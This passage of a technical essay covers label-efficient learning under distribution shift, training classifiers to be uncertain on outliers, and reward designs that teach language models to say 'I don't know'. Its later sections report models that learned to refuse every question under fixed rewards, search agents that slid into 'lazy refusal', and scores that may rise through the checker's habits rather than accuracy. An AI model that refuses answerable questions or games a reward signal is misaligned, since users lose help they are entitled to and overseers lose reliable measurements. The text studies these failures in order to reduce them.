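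Kpotufe and Martinet also assume only that the labelling rule is smooth. A target label is most useful to someone who does not trust the extrapolation. Someone who knows that the log-odds are linear can determine the slope from source data alone and hardly needs labels at x = 4.

### Asking only where neighbours lack labels

In practice nobody knows γ, so Kpotufe and Martinet extended a procedure by Berlind and Urner for choosing which target inputs to label. It pools the labelled source inputs with the unlabelled target inputs and finds the 2k nearest neighbours of each target input. The input needs a label only if fewer than k of these neighbours have one. The extended version checks this for a range of values of k at once.

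With 1,000 source and 1,000 target inputs in the running example, neighbourhoods within 1.36 of zero already have enough labels, because the source is denser there. Further out, the procedure needs enough new labels to make up half of each neighbourhood, or roughly 160 in total if it places them efficiently. With 10,000 source inputs, it requests labels only beyond about 2.8 from zero and needs roughly 55.

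The procedure achieves nearly the optimal rate, and it probably requests no labels when the source is large enough relative to γ and the number of target inputs. Because it doesn't use predictions, a false boundary can't affect which labels it requests, but it will also request labels in a region where every label so far has been the same.

### Labels that nobody observed

A designer can invent labels for sparse regions instead of collecting real ones, for example by training a classifier to make uniform predictions on inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. This requires no expert time, but it works only as well as the classifier can distinguish those inputs from familiar ones.

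In the running example, logistic regression can't become uncertain in the sparse region without also becoming uncertain elsewhere. Adding ten artificial points to the 100 source points, five at −4 and five at 4, each labeled half 0 and half 1, lowers the slope from 1.5 to about 0.49. The probability of class 1 is still 0.87 at x = 4, but at x = 1 it falls from 0.82 to 0.62. A neural network is flexible enough to become uncertain in one region only.

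Hein and colleagues tested two versions of this on image classifiers. The first, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), minimises

average log loss on the training images + λ · E[max_k log P̂(k|z)],

where z is a noise image. The second term is the logarithm of the network's confidence on the noise and is smallest when the prediction is uniform. Half of their noise images were training images with the pixels shuffled, and half were random pixels. They blurred all of them and stretched the contrast. With λ = 1, half of every training batch was noise.

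The second version is ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training). Before each update, it searches the neighbourhood of the noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and trains on that image instead. The second term becomes

λ · E[max over u within 0.3 of z of max_k log P̂(k|u)].

The table gives the average confidence of networks after normal training and after each of the two methods. The altered noise comes from a search like the one in training, but with five times as many steps.

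| Trained on | Tested on | Normal | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | its own test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| | noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| | altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| | house numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| | photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 |
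| | photographs of classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |
| MNIST | pictures of clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| | handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |

Error on familiar images hardly changed, and for CIFAR-10 it was slightly lower with ACET (8.4%) than with normal training (8.9%). CEDA made the networks uncertain on the noise itself but not on slightly altered noise, except on MNIST, while ACET made them uncertain on both.

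The effect on inputs other than noise depended on what the network had learned to recognise. A network trained on house numbers became much less confident about photographs, and one trained on digits became less confident about clothing. But the CIFAR-10 network was as confident as before about photographs of other things, which look far more like its training images than like noise. The digit network likewise stayed confident about letters, which resemble digits. Artificial labels on noise therefore help least with unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, such as a child's chest X-ray.

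These labels also do not remove the growth in confidence that the ReLU theorem predicts. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise until the networks reached 99.9% confidence. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, from 28.1 to 49.8 for SVHN, and from 1.5 to about 3 · 10¹⁵ for MNIST, a scale no image will reach, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After they returned the scaled images to the permitted range of pixel values, the ACET networks were more than 95% confident on 50.2% of them for SVHN, 3.4% for CIFAR-10, and none for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

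### Real images as outliers

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used large collections of real images and text in place of noise. Outlier exposure adds a penalty on these collections to the training loss. For classifiers, the penalty is the log loss against a label that gives every class equal probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that someone must first scrape, curate or download data unlike the training data.

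Outlier exposure penalizes very confident predictions more heavily than CEDA does. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9999 on an outlier has a loss 5.6 bits higher than a uniform prediction under outlier exposure. Under CEDA the difference is 1 bit, which is the maximum possible.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that detectors trained this way recognise kinds of outlier absent from their training data, with significant improvements for both images and text. Li and colleagues partly confirm this. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a collection of small photographs as outliers, and it became better at detecting most of the collections of new classes they tried, but not MNIST digits, probably because digits look nothing like the photographs.

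Accuracy fell on inputs that the network should have been able to classify. Li and colleagues found a drop of more than 10% across the datasets they tested with covariate shift, where the classes stayed the same but the images looked different. Accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Hein and colleagues saw no such loss on familiar images with noise, but they did not measure accuracy on shifted images of known classes. Realistic outliers extend the effect to more of the inputs where a network is overconfident, but also to more of the inputs where its answer was right.

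An artificial label is also a claim about its input. Uniform labels are harmless on noise, which has no diagnosis, but on real X-rays of children they would teach the classifier that half of those children have an enlarged heart. If the true share is 2%, twenty real labels would be far better than thousands of artificial ones.

### The default answer of a language model

With language models, the invented label can be true, because "I don't know" is a correct response to a question the model can't answer. Kang and colleagues showed in finetuning experiments that a model's default answer to unfamiliar questions comes from the unfamiliar examples in its finetuning data. They also found that rewards can set this default.

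One experiment trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model could answer multiple-choice questions with one of four letters or abstain with a fifth. One version earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The other version had the same scoring, except that abstaining scored 0.

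A random guess among four answers earns 0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more randomly and the second abstained more often. Both tended to answer familiar questions correctly. The same contrast appeared with open-ended trivia questions, where abstaining meant saying "I don't know".

For long answers, such as biographies, developers can't simply relabel unfamiliar examples, because a good answer keeps the facts the model knows and leaves out the others. They therefore often train a reward model, a second network whose scores for answers serve as the reward. But a reward model's training data also has sparse regions. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were true, and found that the models came to rate unfamiliar answers as true if all the unfamiliar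 examples in their training data were true, and as false if all of those examples were false.

A reward model that wrongly approves unfamiliar claims trains the language model to invent more of them, whereas one that wrongly rejects them only trains it to say less. Kang and colleagues therefore built what they call a conservative reward model. They had the pretrained model write answers, used an automatic fact-checker to score them (2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one), and trained the reward model on those scores. The reward model started from the same pretrained model that wrote the answers, so both lacked the same knowledge. Where that knowledge was missing, the answers had been mostly false, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores by default.

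The baseline was a standard reward model trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, which had learned many facts that Llama 2 had not. This model greatly overestimated the scores of unfamiliar answers. The table gives the average share of stated facts that were true.

| Task | Finetuning on example answers | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
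| Film and book plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

This share rose mainly because the conservative reward model led to answers with far fewer false facts than the standard one and about as many true ones, not because the model wrote very little. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a programme with puppets, the model finetuned on example answers described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which was wrong only about the "short films".

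The same automatic fact-checker supplied the training scores and the final measurements, so some of the gain could come from habits that raise the checker's scores without improving accuracy. The model is also small and old by the standards of 2026. The mechanism is still relevant to larger models because it depends on which training examples go beyond what a model has learned, not on how much it has learned.

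### Rewards for admitting ignorance

Training that rewards only correct answers makes guessing at least as good as abstaining. More recent work changes the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a paper on training language models to hesitate, uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, the model should then answer when its chance of being right exceeds

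λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, which the paper suggests for help with homework, and 99% for λ = 100, which it suggests for medical diagnosis.

*TruthRL* (2025) also explains why the middle value matters in training. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same question, and training reinforces those that score better than the others in the group. Suppose a group consists of one invented answer and one "I don't know". If both count as failures, they get the same score, and training favors neither. If abstaining earns 0 and inventing an answer earns −1, training reinforces the abstention.

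But fixed rewards can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, models often quickly learned to abstain on every question. A simple calculation suggests how. A model that is right 30% of the time and cannot yet tell which questions it knows averages −0.4 by answering and 0 by abstaining, so in the short term it gets the highest reward by always abstaining. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops. The model then no longer produces the correct answers it needs to learn which questions to attempt.

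One remedy is to set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for search agents, which look for information in several steps before they answer. Refusing is much less work than searching, and the agents drift towards what the paper calls "lazy refusal". The method gives a refusal a base reward of 1 − p^γ, where p is an estimate of the agent's chance of answering that question correctly and γ is an exponent. If p is 0.3, a refusal earns 0.7 with γ = 1 but only 0.45 with γ = 0.5, so a lower exponent makes searching more attractive. The method also applies a penalty when the agent's behaviour collapses across a whole batch of questions.

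Unlike λ, this reward does not represent how much a wrong answer harms the user. It favours refusing questions the agent usually fails and attempting those it usually gets right. This may be better for learning, but it makes the final threshold harder to interpret. Someone who wants 99% reliability on medical questions would still have to check what the trained agent does.

Moderate rewards for abstaining may be enough for some models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that these rewards significantly reduced wrong answers across several models and datasets without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Training on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning could help further, if done carefully. Larger models may do better because they answer more questions correctly, and so gain less by abstaining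 on everything, or because they better distinguish the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.
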